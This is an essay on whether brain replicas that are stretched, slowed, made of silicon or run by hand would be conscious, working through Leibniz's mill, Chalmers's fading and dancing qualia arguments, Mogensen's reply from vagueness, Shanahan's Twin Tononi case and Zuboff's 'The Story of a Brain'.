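# Would a stretched, slowed or hand-run copy of a brain be conscious?

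## What the thought experiments are meant to test

Philosophers of mind use thought experiments in which a conscious brain keeps its pattern of signals but the signals travel in an unusual way. A nerve signal might cross a mile of cable instead of a few centimetres of brain, or wait until a clerk writes it down and carries the note to the next desk. The receiving cell still gets the signal and responds as it would have before. The question is whether anyone would still be having experiences if every signal in the brain were changed this way.

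If consciousness depends only on which signals cause which others, a stretched, slowed or hand-run copy of a brain should be conscious, however odd that seems. Someone who thinks it would not be conscious has to say which change makes the difference, such as the new material, the distance or the delay.

A neuron adds up the signals that reach it and fires if they push it past a threshold. When it fires, a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, runs down its axon, a long thin fibre. The axon ends at synapses, narrow gaps where the spike releases chemicals (neurotransmitters) that make the next neuron more or less likely to fire. The delay between one neuron and the next is the time it takes to run down the axon and cross the gap. Delays matter because whether a neuron fires depends partly on which signals arrive together.

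Stretching a brain does not have to slow its signals. At ten metres per second, a moderate speed for a nerve fibre, a spike covers five centimetres in five milliseconds. If the same fibre were stretched to a mile, the trip would take about two minutes and forty seconds. But an electrical pulse in a copper cable would cross that mile in about eight microseconds, so the builder would have to add a delay to match the original five milliseconds.

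A system is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be that system. The phrase comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, and Seth adopts it as his baseline definition in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, where he says that it probably feels like something to be a bat and probably feels like nothing to be a stone. Searle (2000), in *Consciousness*, gives examples ranging from pains and dreams to doing crossword puzzles. Phenomenal consciousness doesn't require self-awareness, since a pain is conscious even if whoever has it never reflects on it. It also differs from intelligence, which Seth treats as a matter of what a system can do. A copied brain might complain of a headache just when the original would have, but this wouldn't settle whether the copy feels pain.

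### Leibniz's mill

The forerunner of these thought experiments appears in Leibniz's *Monadology*, which he began in 1714. He supposed that a machine could think, feel and perceive, and imagined it enlarged in proportion until a visitor could walk into it as into a mill. The visitor would find parts working on one another and "never anything by which to explain a perception". Leibniz concluded that perception belongs to simple substances, which have no parts, and never to a machine.

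Commentators disagree about how Leibniz's mill argument works. Duncan, in *Leibniz's Mill Arguments Against Materialism*, reads it as an argument from inexplicability: nobody can conceive how shapes and motions could add up to a perception, so perception does not arise naturally in a machine. On Duncan's reading, Leibniz had argued differently in a 1702 letter to the philosopher Pierre Bayle, where he defined perception as the expression of many things in something simple and concluded that a mill cannot perceive because it has parts. That argument is unlikely to have persuaded John Toland, the materialist whom Leibniz was answering, since Toland had no reason to accept the definition. *Leibniz on Internal Action and Why Mills Can't Think* (2019) instead traces the mill argument to the idea that perception is active and matter is passive.

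In the letter to Bayle, Leibniz also imagined an observer whose eyes are sharp enough to see the smallest parts of a body at its normal size, and he thought this observer would be no closer to finding perception. The mill's enlargement therefore only helps the visitor look around, and whatever the mill proves about a giant machine applies equally to an ordinary brain. Leibniz could accept this because he placed perception in simple substances. But anyone who thinks that brains produce consciousness has to conclude that failing to find perception among the parts is poor evidence of its absence. Chalmers (1995) makes a similar reply to more recent cases in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, where he says it seems just as strange that a hundred billion neurons should give rise to consciousness, and yet they do.

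Maniatis (2013), in *Notes on Leibniz thought experiment*, replaces the mill's wheels with neurons and argues that the visitor was wrong to look for a special place where perception happens, because the brain has none. If it had one, the visitor could enlarge that spot, walk in again and find more working parts.

Daniel Dennett coined the term "intuition pump" for a thought experiment designed to elicit a particular intuition. He liked using them himself, but he warned that they are open to abuse because the teller chooses which details the audience attends to. Leibniz directs his visitor's attention to the wheels of an enlarged machine and doesn't mention time. If a real brain were made a thousand times larger in every dimension, with its molecules still at their ordinary size, a spike moving at its old speed would take a thousand times longer to run down its axon. Neurotransmitters cross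 the synapse by diffusion, and diffusion time grows with the square of the distance, so that step would take a million times longer, and the relative timing of the two steps would change.

### What counts as the same computation

A functionalist would tell Leibniz's visitor to study the pattern in which the parts act on one another. Functional organisation is that pattern: the causal relations among a system's parts, inputs and outputs, described without saying what the parts consist of. Chalmers specifies it by giving a number of components, a set of possible states for each, and rules for how each component's state depends on the previous states of all the components and on the inputs. (Further rules fix the outputs.) For *n* components one can write

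sᵢ(t + 1) = fᵢ(s₁(t), …, sₙ(t), x(t))

where sᵢ is the state of component *i*, fᵢ is its rule and *x* is the input. No material, size or distance appears in the formula. The letter *t* counts steps, and a step could last a millisecond or a week.

A replica is a system built to have the same functional organisation as a particular brain, at a stated level of detail. Chalmers also requires the two to be in corresponding states, since a sleeping twin might share someone's organisation without sharing her experiences. He argues that any such replica of a conscious system, given fine enough detail, has exactly the same kind of experiences. His claim is about the laws of nature in the actual world, so being able to imagine an unconscious replica does not count against it. Mogensen points out in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that those laws might allow only neurons and similar cells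 to realise the organisation. Chalmers could then be right about replicas even though a conscious brain made of water-pipes was impossible.

Computational functionalism is the view that running the right computation is enough for consciousness, whatever runs it. Seth uses "computation" in Alan Turing's sense to mean a procedure that manipulates a finite set of symbols by a finite set of rules, and he notes that only the order of the steps matters. A clerk with pen and paper can carry out such a procedure, so a computational functionalist cannot object to a paper brain merely because it is slow. Functionalists who count the exact timing of signals as part of the brain's functional organisation can object, but they are not computational functionalists.

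Which computation the copy must run depends on the level of detail at which the brain is described. At the level of spikes, a clerk records when each neuron fires and applies a rule for which incoming spikes make it fire. At the level of synapses, he also tracks the strength of every connection and how use changes it. At the level of molecules, he also has to track where neurotransmitters land and how chemicals such as nitric oxide spread. Seth mentions that nitric oxide diffuses freely across cell membranes, so it is not confined to the connections between neurons. Two systems could match spike for spike but differ in their molecules, in which case they would run the same computation at the level of spikes and different computations at the level of molecules.

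Chalmers requires a description fine enough to fix everything the system is disposed to do, and he thinks the level of neurons probably suffices. Searle treats the right level as unsettled, with candidates ranging from large groups of neurons down to microtubules, tiny filaments inside the cell. *Computational functionalism probably can't explain phenomenal consciousness* separates two claims that people often confuse. The first is that a simulation of a brain down to its atoms would have the brain's experiences. The second is that a coarser simulation, which could run in real time on a computer small enough to fit on Earth, would also have them. The essay rejects both, but one could accept the first and deny the second.

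A coarse replica of a brain is easy to picture, but a critic can always object that it leaves out something consciousness depends on. A molecule-level replica avoids this objection, but it is very hard to imagine clerks or machinery doing the work, so intuitions about the case are less trustworthy.

### Views on which the computation is not enough

Three groups of theories give reasons to doubt that a replica would be conscious, and they locate the trouble in different places.

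Searle holds that brain processes cause consciousness and that it is a biological phenomenon in the same sense as digestion and photosynthesis. Seth defends a form of biological naturalism in which only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them, and life need not be carbon-based. He compares a simulated brain to a simulated rainstorm, which makes nothing wet. He recognises that the comparison works only if consciousness is not a computation, because simulating a computation carries it out. Searle and Seth both give reasons to doubt that the paper brain would be conscious. Living neurons moved miles apart are a harder case for them, since every cell is still alive. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, objects that most of the properties Seth appeals to might not be unique to living systems.

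Integrated information theory (IIT) identifies an experience with the cause-effect structure of a physical system, roughly the ways in which its parts, singly and together, constrain one another's past and future states. The quantity Φ measures how far that structure is irreducible to separate pieces. It depends on how the system is physically wired, whatever the system is made of. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) illustrates this with two computers that behave identically but have Φ values of 391.25 and less than 6. In *Consciousness: Here, There but Not Everywhere*, Tononi and Koch (2014) conclude that a computer simulating a brain down to its synapses and axons would not have the brain's consciousness, because the analysis applies to the machine's real components, such as its transistors, and not to the virtual neurons. By the same reasoning, an analysis of a paper brain would examine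 how the clerks, desks and notes physically affect one another.

Electromagnetic field theories put consciousness in the field that the brain's moving charges generate. McFadden (2020), in *Integrating information in the brain's EM field*, calls this field the physical substrate of consciousness. *Theoretical Models of Consciousness* explains that the fields of closely packed neurons merge into one complex field, which affects how likely neighbouring cells are to fire. Moving the cells a mile apart would destroy that common field, even if every spike still arrived on time. Electromagnetic field theories are a minority position. Hunt, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Electromagnetic field theories of consciousness*, date the first proposal to more than 70 years ago, and *Electromagnetism's Bridge Across the Explanatory Gap* criticizes two major reviews of theories of consciousness for omitting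 electromagnetic fields as a basis for consciousness.

### Five things the cases change

The theories disagree about the cases because the cases alter different features of the brain. There are five such features.

| What changes | Example | Who would expect it to matter |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Silicon chips take over from neurons | Searle and Seth, if the chips lack what living cells contribute |
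| Distance | Neurons sit miles apart, and their signals still arrive on time | McFadden, because the fields no longer merge |
| Speed | Each step takes a minute | Anyone who thinks that duration matters as well as order |
| Causal connection between the parts | Each cell repeats its recorded activity and no longer responds to the others | Functionalists and defenders of IIT |
| Whether the parts are themselves minds | A person does the job of each neuron | Anyone who denies that a conscious system can have conscious parts |

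Computational functionalists can side with the sceptics only on the causal connection row. A functional organisation consists of dependencies, including what each part would have done if the others had behaved differently. A recording has none of these dependencies, even when its spikes match the original's exactly. Similarly, *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that even inactive elements count on IIT, so a neuron that stays silent can make a difference to the experience because it could have fired.

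A replica can be slowed uniformly or partially. In a uniform slowdown, every delay and internal process stretches by the same factor, so signals that used to arrive together still do. In a partial slowdown, some connections or processes lag while the rest keep their normal pace, so neurons may fire at the wrong moments or not at all. If that happens, the replica no longer has the original's pattern of activity, and judging it unconscious gives little evidence about whether slowness itself matters.

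Distance also limits speed. Light travels about 1,500 kilometres in five milliseconds, so no physical signal can preserve a five-millisecond delay between cells that are further apart than that. A thought experiment that separates them this widely must also slow their signalling.

Many versions of these thought experiments change several features at once. In the opening example of the clerks, paper replaces tissue, the brain is spread over an office, milliseconds become minutes, every cause passes through somebody's reading and writing, and there is a conscious person at every junction. Ned Block's case, in which the population of China does the work of a brain, makes much the same changes. Searle's brain of water pipes changes at least the material and presumably the speed. Someone who feels sure that none of these systems is conscious may be reacting to any one of the changes, or to how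 strange they look in combination, and cannot tell which from the feeling alone.

The remedy is to change one feature and hold the others constant, as an experimenter would. Chalmers's fading qualia argument comes close to this. Silicon chips replace neurons one at a time, each doing the same job in the same place and at the same speed, so only the material changes.

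## Replacing neurons one at a time with equally fast parts

Philosophers were arguing about gradual replacement well before Chalmers gave his version. The cognitive scientist Pylyshyn (1980) used the idea in *The 'causal power' of machines*, a short commentary on Searle. Searle had argued that a mechanism can have thoughts about the world only if its causal powers equal the brain's, and that running a program does not supply those powers. Pylyshyn imagined replacing brain cells one at a time with chips, each with the same input-output function as the cell it replaced. If Searle was right, the brain's owner would keep talking just as she does now, but at some point she would stop meaning anything by it. Pylyshyn was concerned with meaning, but we can also ask whether she would stop feeling anything.

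In *After Life*, an article adapted from his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec (1989) described the idea as a surgical procedure. Moravec, a roboticist, wanted a way to move a person's mind into a machine. The patient stays awake while a robot surgeon rests a hand fitted with microscopic instruments on the surface of her brain. The instruments scan the top few millimetres and pick up the pulses passing among the neurons, and the surgeon uses these measurements to write a program that models that layer. A computer beside the table runs the program on copies of the inputs the living tissue is receiving. The surgeon compares the program's output with the tissue's and adjusts the program until the two agree almost perfectly.

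The patient then gets a button. While she holds it down, electrodes in the hand override the nearby neurons and send the program's output where the tissue would have sent its own. Moravec expects her to feel no difference. Once she is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the tissue and continues layer by layer until the skull is empty.

The button is a weak test of whether the simulated layer contributes to her experience. The rest of her brain gets the same signals whether she presses it or not, so she will report no difference even if the layer contributes nothing. Her report shows that the program is accurate, which the surgeon already knew from comparing the outputs.

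### The fading qualia argument

Chalmers tried to draw a conclusion about experience from the same procedure without relying on the patient's word. He supposes that a silicon replica of him, which he calls Robot, has no qualia, the felt qualities of experience such as the look of red or the throb of a headache. He then imagines a series of systems that leads from him to Robot. The first chip has tiny transducers that take in electrical signals and chemicals, and effectors that put out the right ones in response. Once chips have replaced two neighbouring neurons, a digital link replaces the chemistry between them. If the glial cells, the brain's other main type of cell, turn out to matter, the surgeon replaces those too.

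1. Suppose that Robot, which has a conscious person's functional organisation in silicon, has no experience.
2. A long series of small replacements leads from the person to Robot. Every system in the series has the same functional organisation, so they all behave identically.
3. Along the series, experience vanishes suddenly, fades gradually or does not change.
4. It does not vanish suddenly.
5. It does not fade gradually.
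6. So it does not change, Robot is conscious, and the supposition in step 1 is false.

Chalmers offers this as an argument about what is plausible and says that nobody should expect proof in this area.

He argues against sudden loss. If replacing a single neuron could remove a whole field of experience, the laws of nature would contain a jump unlike any that physicists have found. The location of the jump would also be arbitrary, with no reason for it to come at 50 per cent silicon rather than 25. And the surgeon could replace the critical neuron a few molecules at a time, in which case replacing a handful of molecules would remove the whole field of experience.

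Many physical systems do change abruptly when something else changes slightly. Mogensen discusses a model by Miguel Ángel Sebastián and Manolo Martínez in which the vividness of experience, *H*, changes over time according to

dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵

where *L* tracks the number of active neurons. While *L* stays above −1/4, *H* can rest at a steady value of about 0.71 or more. If *L* drops slightly below −1/4, that steady value disappears and *H* runs down to zero. So replacing one neuron could be enough to extinguish experience. But as Mogensen points out, Sebastián and Martínez give no reason to think that vividness follows an equation of this kind, and *H* still passes through every value between 0.71 and zero on its way down. The subject would go through a period of faded experience, quickly or slowly, and Chalmers's objection to fading would apply to that period.

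His objection to fading concerns a system halfway along the series, whom he calls Joe. Joe is at a basketball game, and he sees tepid pink and murky brown uniforms where the original person would see bright red and yellow. He hears the crowd's roar as a distant rumble and feels a throbbing headache as the mildest twinge. Yet he praises the vivid colours and complains about the noise, because his functional organisation is the same as the original's. If a judgement is a functional state, he also sincerely judges that the colours are vivid. Joe is conscious and rational but wrong about nearly everything he is experiencing.

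Chalmers finds this very hard to believe. He assumes that a conscious being whose reasoning works properly can generally judge its own experience correctly. When people fall asleep, their experience fades, but their abilities fade too, and they don't think they are wide awake. People with Anton syndrome are blind but insist they can see. Chalmers doesn't count them as counterexamples because their capacity to form beliefs is damaged, whereas Joe reasons as well as anyone.

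The argument depends mainly on this assumption, which is open to challenge. Ned Block, as Mogensen reports, objects that something has plainly gone wrong with Joe, since the processes he uses to inspect his own experience are misfiring. Chalmers says that they are working perfectly because they are functionally identical to the original's. But defining "working" by functional organisation alone assumes that the material doesn't matter, which is the point in dispute. The everyday evidence that people judge their experiences correctly also comes entirely from people with living brains. Someone who suspects that silicon cannot support experience already believes that Robot's reports are false, and Joe's reports come from the same functional processes. Chalmers thinks it matters that Joe is conscious, so that there is someone to be mistaken. Perhaps it does, but the sceptic can reasonably ask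 why a little experience should make the reports more reliable.

### The dancing qualia argument

Even if the fading argument works, Robot might see blue where the original sees red. The systems in between would see intermediate colours and still tell shades apart correctly, so none of them would be badly wrong about its experience. Chalmers has a separate argument for this case.

The argument compares systems that are 0, 10, 20 per cent silicon and so on up to 100. Red and blue are too different to be connected by ten unnoticeable steps, so at least two neighbouring systems must have noticeably different experiences. For simplicity, we can assume that the first of these two systems sees red and the second sees blue. They differ in only a tenth of their parts. We then build a silicon copy of the neural circuit that makes up this tenth and install it in the first subject's head as a backup.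 Both circuits receive the same inputs, so their states stay matched, and a switch determines which of them drives the rest of the brain.

The subject looks at an apple and someone flips the switch. She now has the second system's organisation and materials, apart from an idle neural circuit, so the apple should turn blue for her, then red again when the switch is flipped back. Her colours could keep changing like this and she would never remark on it, because the organisation that governs what she says and thinks is the same in both positions. Chalmers finds it absurd that an attentive, rational person's experience could change so much without her being able to notice.

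Chalmers chose a tenth of the brain because switching half of it might create a new person, who would have no earlier colour to compare with the present one. Switching very little might make a change too small for anyone to detect. He thinks he could go as high as 20 or 25 per cent. He adds that colour experience may depend on one small area of the visual cortex, in which case a small swap would produce the whole change.

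The fading argument requires Joe to be able to tell what his experience is like now, while the dancing argument only requires the subject to notice when her experience changes. The switch can also be used against the claim that silicon has no experience, since the apple would then go from vivid to dull and back without her noticing. In 1995 Chalmers thought this made dancing qualia the stronger argument. According to Mogensen, Chalmers had come to consider fading qualia the stronger one by 2010.

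Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, rejects the argument. The back of the brain sends exactly the same signals to the front in both positions of the switch, so he sees nothing absurd in the idea that introspection would miss a real difference. This seems right, because Chalmers designed the switch so that no sign of the change could reach the processes that would report it. Someone who thinks experience depends partly on what the brain is made of would therefore expect the subject to report no change, so the lack of a report is not evidence against that view.

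Chalmers also worries that if experience depended on the brain's material, everyone's experience of colour might be changing all the time without anyone noticing, because the brain's molecules change constantly while its organisation stays fixed. This is a problem for a theory that ties experience to the exact molecules. It is less of a problem for Searle or Seth, who can say that living tissue remains living tissue as its molecules are replaced, and that swapping in a chip is a real change in kind.

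Özkural (2018), in *What Is It Like to Be a Brain Simulation?*, takes a middle position that the dancing argument should rule out if it works. He expects a simulated brain to have experiences with the same structure as the original's but a different "texture", much as a digital copy of a film stores the same pictures in another medium. He says the simulation would claim that nothing had changed because it would replay its memories in the new texture too, and so would have nothing left to compare with. This explanation fits a complete upload better than it fits the switch, where nine-tenths of the brain stays as it was and the flip takes only a moment.

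### Experience that shrinks while the behaviour goes on

Searle suggests in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), in a passage Chalmers quotes, that a person whose neurons were gradually replaced might notice the effect and be unable to say so. In his scenario, the patient's field of experience shrinks as silicon replaces more of her brain. Doctors hold up a red object and ask what she sees. She wants to shout that she is going blind, but hears her own voice say, beyond her control, that she sees a red object. Her experience eventually disappears, while her behaviour stays the same throughout.

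On this account the patient is not mistaken, so Chalmers's complaint about Joe does not apply to her. But her horror has to take place somewhere. Her remaining neurons are doing what they would have done in the intact brain, where they helped to produce thoughts about basketball. The chips are doing what the missing neurons would have done, and Searle would hardly want to say that the chips are horrified. So nothing in her head could constitute the thought "I'm going blind". Chalmers concludes that only a very strong dualist, who thinks beliefs can change without any change in how the brain works, could accept the story. This is the most convincing part of his paper. Searle also suggested that the chips might leave the patient paralysed. Bad chips could do that, but they would not preserve her functional organisation, so the argument would not apply to them.

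Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, give a non-physicalist reply that has the same problem. They defend what they call biological idealism, the view that experience is fundamental and that a living, self-maintaining body is what an individual subject looks like from the outside. On this view, a chip can copy a neuron's function but is not part of a living body, so each replacement removes part of the subject. They predict that the patient would undergo progressive depersonalisation, with her thoughts feeling mechanical or foreign until experience stopped and "only a speaking automaton" was left.

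They also say the prediction is testable in principle, because if a patient behaved and described herself exactly as before after complete replacement, that would be evidence against their view. But they accept that the chips preserve her behaviour perfectly, and describing oneself is behaviour. If she tells her doctors that her thoughts feel foreign, the chips have failed to reproduce her original organisation. If her thoughts feel foreign but she doesn't say so, she is like Searle's patient, and nothing in her brain accounts for the feeling.

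Bekkers and Ciaunica offer some evidence from artificial limbs. Between 90 and 98 per cent of amputees feel a vivid phantom limb, and one user of a prosthesis compared wearing it to "fitting a dead thing to your live body". Surgeons get better results, including more natural patterns of brain activity, when they reroute nerves to connect with the device. Bekkers and Ciaunica call this a mild analogue of what they predict for the brain. But an ordinary artificial arm doesn't send the brain the signals that the old arm sent, so it isn't a functional duplicate. A functionalist would also expect the arm to feel more like the user's own if some of those signals were restored.

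### Mogensen's reply from vagueness

A defender of biological theories can do better by denying that Joe has dull experiences. Mogensen supposes that an experience is a certain pattern of brain activity, just as water is H₂O. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that it is a pattern of *brain* activity. He compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle that admirers replace with gold, one tiny piece at a time. At some stage it is neither definitely true nor definitely false that a bronze of Aristotle stands on the pedestal, but there is never a bronze of anybody else.

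In the same way, it is indeterminate whether Joe has the original vivid experience, but he definitely has no other, such as an experience of tepid pink. Nobody who is definitely conscious is wrong about their experience, which is consistent with Chalmers's assumption about introspection. Experience also doesn't vanish at a particular step. If the systems are numbered from X₁, the original person, to Xₙ, Robot, the statement "Xᵢ has the experience" becomes less true as *i* increases, but we can't truly say of any system that it has the experience and the next one lacks it.

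That account assumes that vague statements are neither true nor false in borderline cases. Philosophers called epistemicists think instead that every vague word has a sharp boundary that nobody can locate. On their view, the system stops being a brain when one particular neuron is replaced, and vivid experience stops with it. Mogensen argues that this needn't be mysterious. If someone writes "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" over and over, more faintly each time, the pencil marks fade but the sentence never describes paler socks, and eventually there is no sentence on the page. An experience might similarly weaken as a physical process while still presenting the same bright uniforms until the end.

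The order of replacement matters. Suppose the surgeon replaces every neuron that handles vision before touching any others. A biological theorist would presumably say that Joe has lost his sight and kept his hearing. But then Joe is definitely conscious and believes he can see, so the fading argument applies again. To avoid this, Mogensen adds a second assumption, holism: the parts of an experience are conscious only because they belong to a conscious whole. The neurons that handle sound produce an experience of sound only as part of a brain-wide pattern. In Joe that pattern still includes visual information, now supplied by chips, so either the entire original experience is there, or none of it is, or it is indeterminate which.

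Holism of this kind doesn't imply that people who are blind from brain damage have no experiences. Their remaining neurons take part in a pattern that lacks visual information but is still clearly one of brain activity.

Mogensen admits that both assumptions are controversial, but they are awkward for Chalmers to reject. Chalmers accepts holism himself, with some caveats. He has the intuition that consciousness has no borderline cases, but what counts as brain activity obviously has them, so using this intuition against someone who identifies consciousness with brain activity comes close to assuming that she is wrong. An opponent could reject holism by arguing that activity confined to the visual areas can be an experience in its own right. But such activity might never reach the processes that produce reports, in which case people with normal brains could have experiences that they fail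 to judge correctly. That would undermine the assumption about introspection on which the fading argument depends.

Searle could use the holist half of this reply. His later work describes experiences as features of one unified field, which fits holism better than it fits his earlier picture of a patient who loses her sight but can still think clearly. However, Mogensen lists him among the philosophers who deny that consciousness has borderline cases.

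Vagueness also weakens Chalmers's switch argument. If a swap only makes it less definite that the subject sees red, no second colour appears for her to notice. The reply therefore lets biological theorists give a consistent account of every stage of the replacement, but it gives no reason to think that experience is brain activity. A functionalist can say that the important pattern remains just as definite throughout the same series.

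### Whether a chip could do a neuron's job

The discussion so far assumes that a chip can do what a neuron does. Mogensen cites the philosophers Rosa Cao and Peter Godfrey-Smith, who doubt that anything except neurons and similar cells could. The chip in Chalmers's story receives and sends signals. A real neuron also consumes oxygen, repairs itself, alters its own connections and releases substances that drift to cells it isn't connected to. Adding all these functions to the chip might simply produce another neuron.

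Bekkers and Ciaunica summarise a related objection from Seth. A program can move from one ordinary computer to another because what it computes doesn't depend on how the transistors work. Seth and others argue that function can't be separated so cleanly from material in the brain, because the brain's large-scale activity depends on the chemistry that keeps each cell alive. On this view, nobody can reproduce a neuron's functional role without its metabolism.

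Chalmers replies that in that case there are no silicon replicas, so they can't be counterexamples to his principle. He also thinks that gradual replacement must be possible between some pairs of systems, and that it would be odd for his principle to hold for those and fail for others. This works as a defence of the principle, but it gives up much of what made the principle interesting, since most people want to know whether a brain of silicon or paper could be conscious.

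The strength of the objection depends on which of a neuron's activities a replica has to copy. Chalmers requires it to copy only those that affect what the person is disposed to do. Suppose the chip doesn't release nitric oxide as the neuron did. If this omission would eventually change the person's behaviour, the engineers have more work to do, and Cao may be right that the work never ends. If it would not change her behaviour under any circumstances, the chip is good enough by Chalmers's standard. The objector then has to say that nitric oxide matters to experience without affecting anything the person could do or say, and the fading argument was meant to counter claims of that kind.

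### Replacing a critic of functionalism

Shanahan (2015), in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, uses gradual replacement to argue against Tononi and Koch's claim, based on integrated information theory, that a digital simulation of a brain would experience nothing. Φ depends on physical wiring, so Chalmers's chips might keep it high if they were connected as the neurons were. Shanahan therefore has nanobots send each neuron's inputs to an outside computer and bring back the result. As more neurons are simulated, the fibres between them disappear, along with the physical feedback loops that keep Φ high.

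In the thought experiment, Giulio Tononi's neurons are replaced without his knowledge. His replacement, Twin Tononi, goes on defending the theory and insisting that he is conscious. Then he sees a scan of his head in which the biological neurons are inactive. He can refuse to believe the scan, admit that he isn't conscious or give up his objection to functionalism. Shanahan thinks he would give up the objection. The original Tononi treats his own consciousness as the one thing he is certain of, and whatever leads him to say so has an exact functional counterpart in his twin.

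Tononi can answer that his twin would say this and be wrong. Shanahan anticipates this answer and asks how Tononi knows he isn't wrong too. Tononi has never measured the Φ of his own brain, and its value plays no part in producing his claim to be conscious, so he would make the same claim if Φ were close to zero.

That is a serious difficulty, and it affects more than integrated information theory. Anyone who thinks that experience depends on something beyond functional organisation has to explain how people know they have it, when they would say they had it even if they didn't. One possible answer is that a person in pain knows it by having the pain, whatever causes her to talk about it. Twin Tononi would use the same words, but he would have no pain to know about. Shanahan has not ruled out this answer.

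Shanahan tries to settle the matter with a hypothetical offer of $10,000. Someone would turn Tononi into his twin, torture the twin, erase the memory and then restore the biological brain. If the twin feels nothing, Tononi would lose nothing by accepting. Shanahan bets that not even the most dedicated and impoverished follower of the theory would accept. He is probably right, but a person who was 95 per cent sure of the theory would still have a good reason to refuse, since $10,000 isn't worth a one-in-twenty chance of being tortured. A refusal would show that Tononi has some doubt, but the theory could still be true. Shanahan wants both sides to stop deciding in advance which systems are conscious, and he isn't trying to refute the theory altogether or to establish functionalism.

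### Each part has to keep pace

In all of these stories, the replaced parts work alongside living neurons, so they must run at the same pace. Moravec notes that neurons switch less than a thousand times a second, while the electronics of his day already switched billions of times. A chip that performs a billion steps a second can perform a million in each millisecond of the brain's activity, so it will usually finish early and have to wait. Moravec's computer therefore has a speed control, which stays on "slow" during the operation to keep the simulation in step with what is left of the brain. The patient can turn it to "fast" only afterwards.

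The designer also has to add delay to the connections to match nerve fibres. A wire between two of Chalmers's chips would carry a signal across five centimetres in about a quarter of a nanosecond, roughly twenty million times faster than a nerve fibre.

A part that runs late causes the same kind of trouble, and adding a delay can't fix it. Chalmers extends his argument to brains in which tiny people, or eventually just one, do the neurons' work. For the argument to apply while any neurons remain, those people have to work as fast as neurons. An ordinary clerk might need five seconds to read a note, look up a rule and write a reply, which is several thousand times too long. If one such clerk replaced a neuron in a working brain, the neighbouring cells would have changed state before the reply arrived. The system would no longer have the original's organisation, so step 2 of the fading argument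 would fail at that replacement.

Getting from a living brain to a slow replica would require first replacing all the neurons with parts that run at normal speed, then slowing down the finished replica. Chalmers recognises that his switch cannot connect a fast system to a slow one, since neither would work properly with a circuit taken from the other. He suggests changing the speed of one to match the other, and concedes that this leaves open whether the change of speed itself alters experience. He thinks it would be arbitrary if speed made a difference when nothing else did, but his argument from the switch applies only where each new part runs as fast as its neighbours.

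## A brain divided between laboratories, then played back from recordings

A late connection can disrupt a working brain just as a slow part can. In Zuboff's *The Story of a Brain* (1981), a team of scientists runs into this problem and solves it without noticing what they lose by doing so. While Chalmers changed the brain's material and kept the causal links between its parts, Zuboff keeps the neurons and removes, one at a time, the conditions under which they normally work together.

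The story begins with a rich young man whose body is rotting away, except for his nervous system. His scientist friends move his brain into a bath of nutrients and attach a machine that can produce any pattern of firing in it. They accept what they call the neural theory of experience, which says that the activity of a person's brain determines whether he is having an experience and what it is like. (Some of them think the experience consists of the activity, others that the activity causes it.) On this theory, if the brain does exactly what it would have done at the edge of a frozen pond, the young man has the experience of seeing the pond. So his friends use paid volunteers to find out which patterns of firing go with pleasant situations, and they produce those patterns in his brain.

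### Wires, radio and cartridges

One night a drunken watchman stumbles, plunges his arm into the bath and splits the brain into its two hemispheres. The halves would take two months to grow back together. A scientist named Bert proposes connecting each severed neuron to its former partner on the other side with a tiny wire, so that impulses can cross as before.

The team has already decided that the young man can do without his body and the pond, because they only bring about the neural activity. It now wants to treat the closeness of his two hemispheres the same way. A colleague called Cassander asks whether a whole-brain experience might require proximity, even if the firing stays the same without it. The others ask how the hemispheres would know that wires joined them. They argue that nothing about the wires would register in the parts of the brain that handle speech or thought, and that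 if someone attached a mouth, the young man would say he was having fun. Cassander can only mutter about the disruption of some "experiential field". McFadden's theory would give him an argument, since the fields of the two halves would no longer merge.

An objection about timing rules out the wires. Someone points out that an impulse normally crosses between the hemispheres in practically no time, and that the wires would add a slight delay while impulses inside each hemisphere kept their usual pace. The brain would behave as if one region had slowed down, which would garble the overall pattern.

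This is a partial slowdown, and even a small one can greatly disrupt the brain's activity. Suppose a neuron in the left hemisphere fires only when a signal from its neighbour and a signal from the right hemisphere arrive together, and that each signal's effect fades to about a third of its strength in ten milliseconds and a twentieth in thirty. If the signal from the right comes thirty milliseconds late, almost nothing of the neighbour's signal is left for it to add to, and the neuron doesn't fire. The cells it would have set off don't fire either, or fire at other times. Some of them send signals back to the right hemisphere, so its activity changes too. A delay in one bundle of wires can therefore change the activity of the entire brain, and by the scientists' own theory a different pattern may mean a different experience. If the young man lost consciousness, nobody could attribute it to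 the distance itself, because the delay could have caused it by changing his brain activity.

The next suggestion is to connect the hemispheres by radio. An "impulse cartridge" on each cut surface would pick up the impulses leaving that hemisphere and deliver the ones arriving from the other. The man who proposes this believes that radio waves take no time to travel. His colleagues correct him, and the group abandons the plan.

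The team gives up too soon. Radio crosses ten kilometres in about a thirtieth of a millisecond, far less time than a nerve fibre needs to carry a signal across a head, so the cartridges could have delayed each signal until it was due. The team could also have slowed everything else in both hemispheres to match. Either way, the hemispheres would have kept acting on each other.

To remove the delay, Bert replaces the transmitter with a programmer, a device that plays into each hemisphere the impulses it would have received from the other. The scientists know the pattern in advance, so every impulse can arrive exactly on time. But signals no longer travel between the hemispheres, so if the right one fell silent, the left would go on receiving the same impulses.

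Cassander protests that the team has now dropped causal connection as well as proximity. He gets the same answer: the neural activity would be the same whether a radio or a program fed the cartridge, and a mouth would still report the experience. But this time the mouth's report can't be evidence that the two halves are having an experience together. With working wires, what the left hemisphere makes the mouth say depends partly on what the right hemisphere is doing. With the programmed cartridges, the mouth would say the same thing even if someone had thrown the right hemisphere away.

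### From two halves to a billion baths

Once the causal links are gone, the other conditions are soon dropped too. Neither hemisphere affects the other, so one laboratory can run its half on one day and a laboratory across town can run the other half on a different day. Cassander laments the loss of synchronisation, but his colleagues reply that neither half could register when the other one ran. They also see no need to keep the two halves facing each other, so they drop the condition of spatial arrangement as well.

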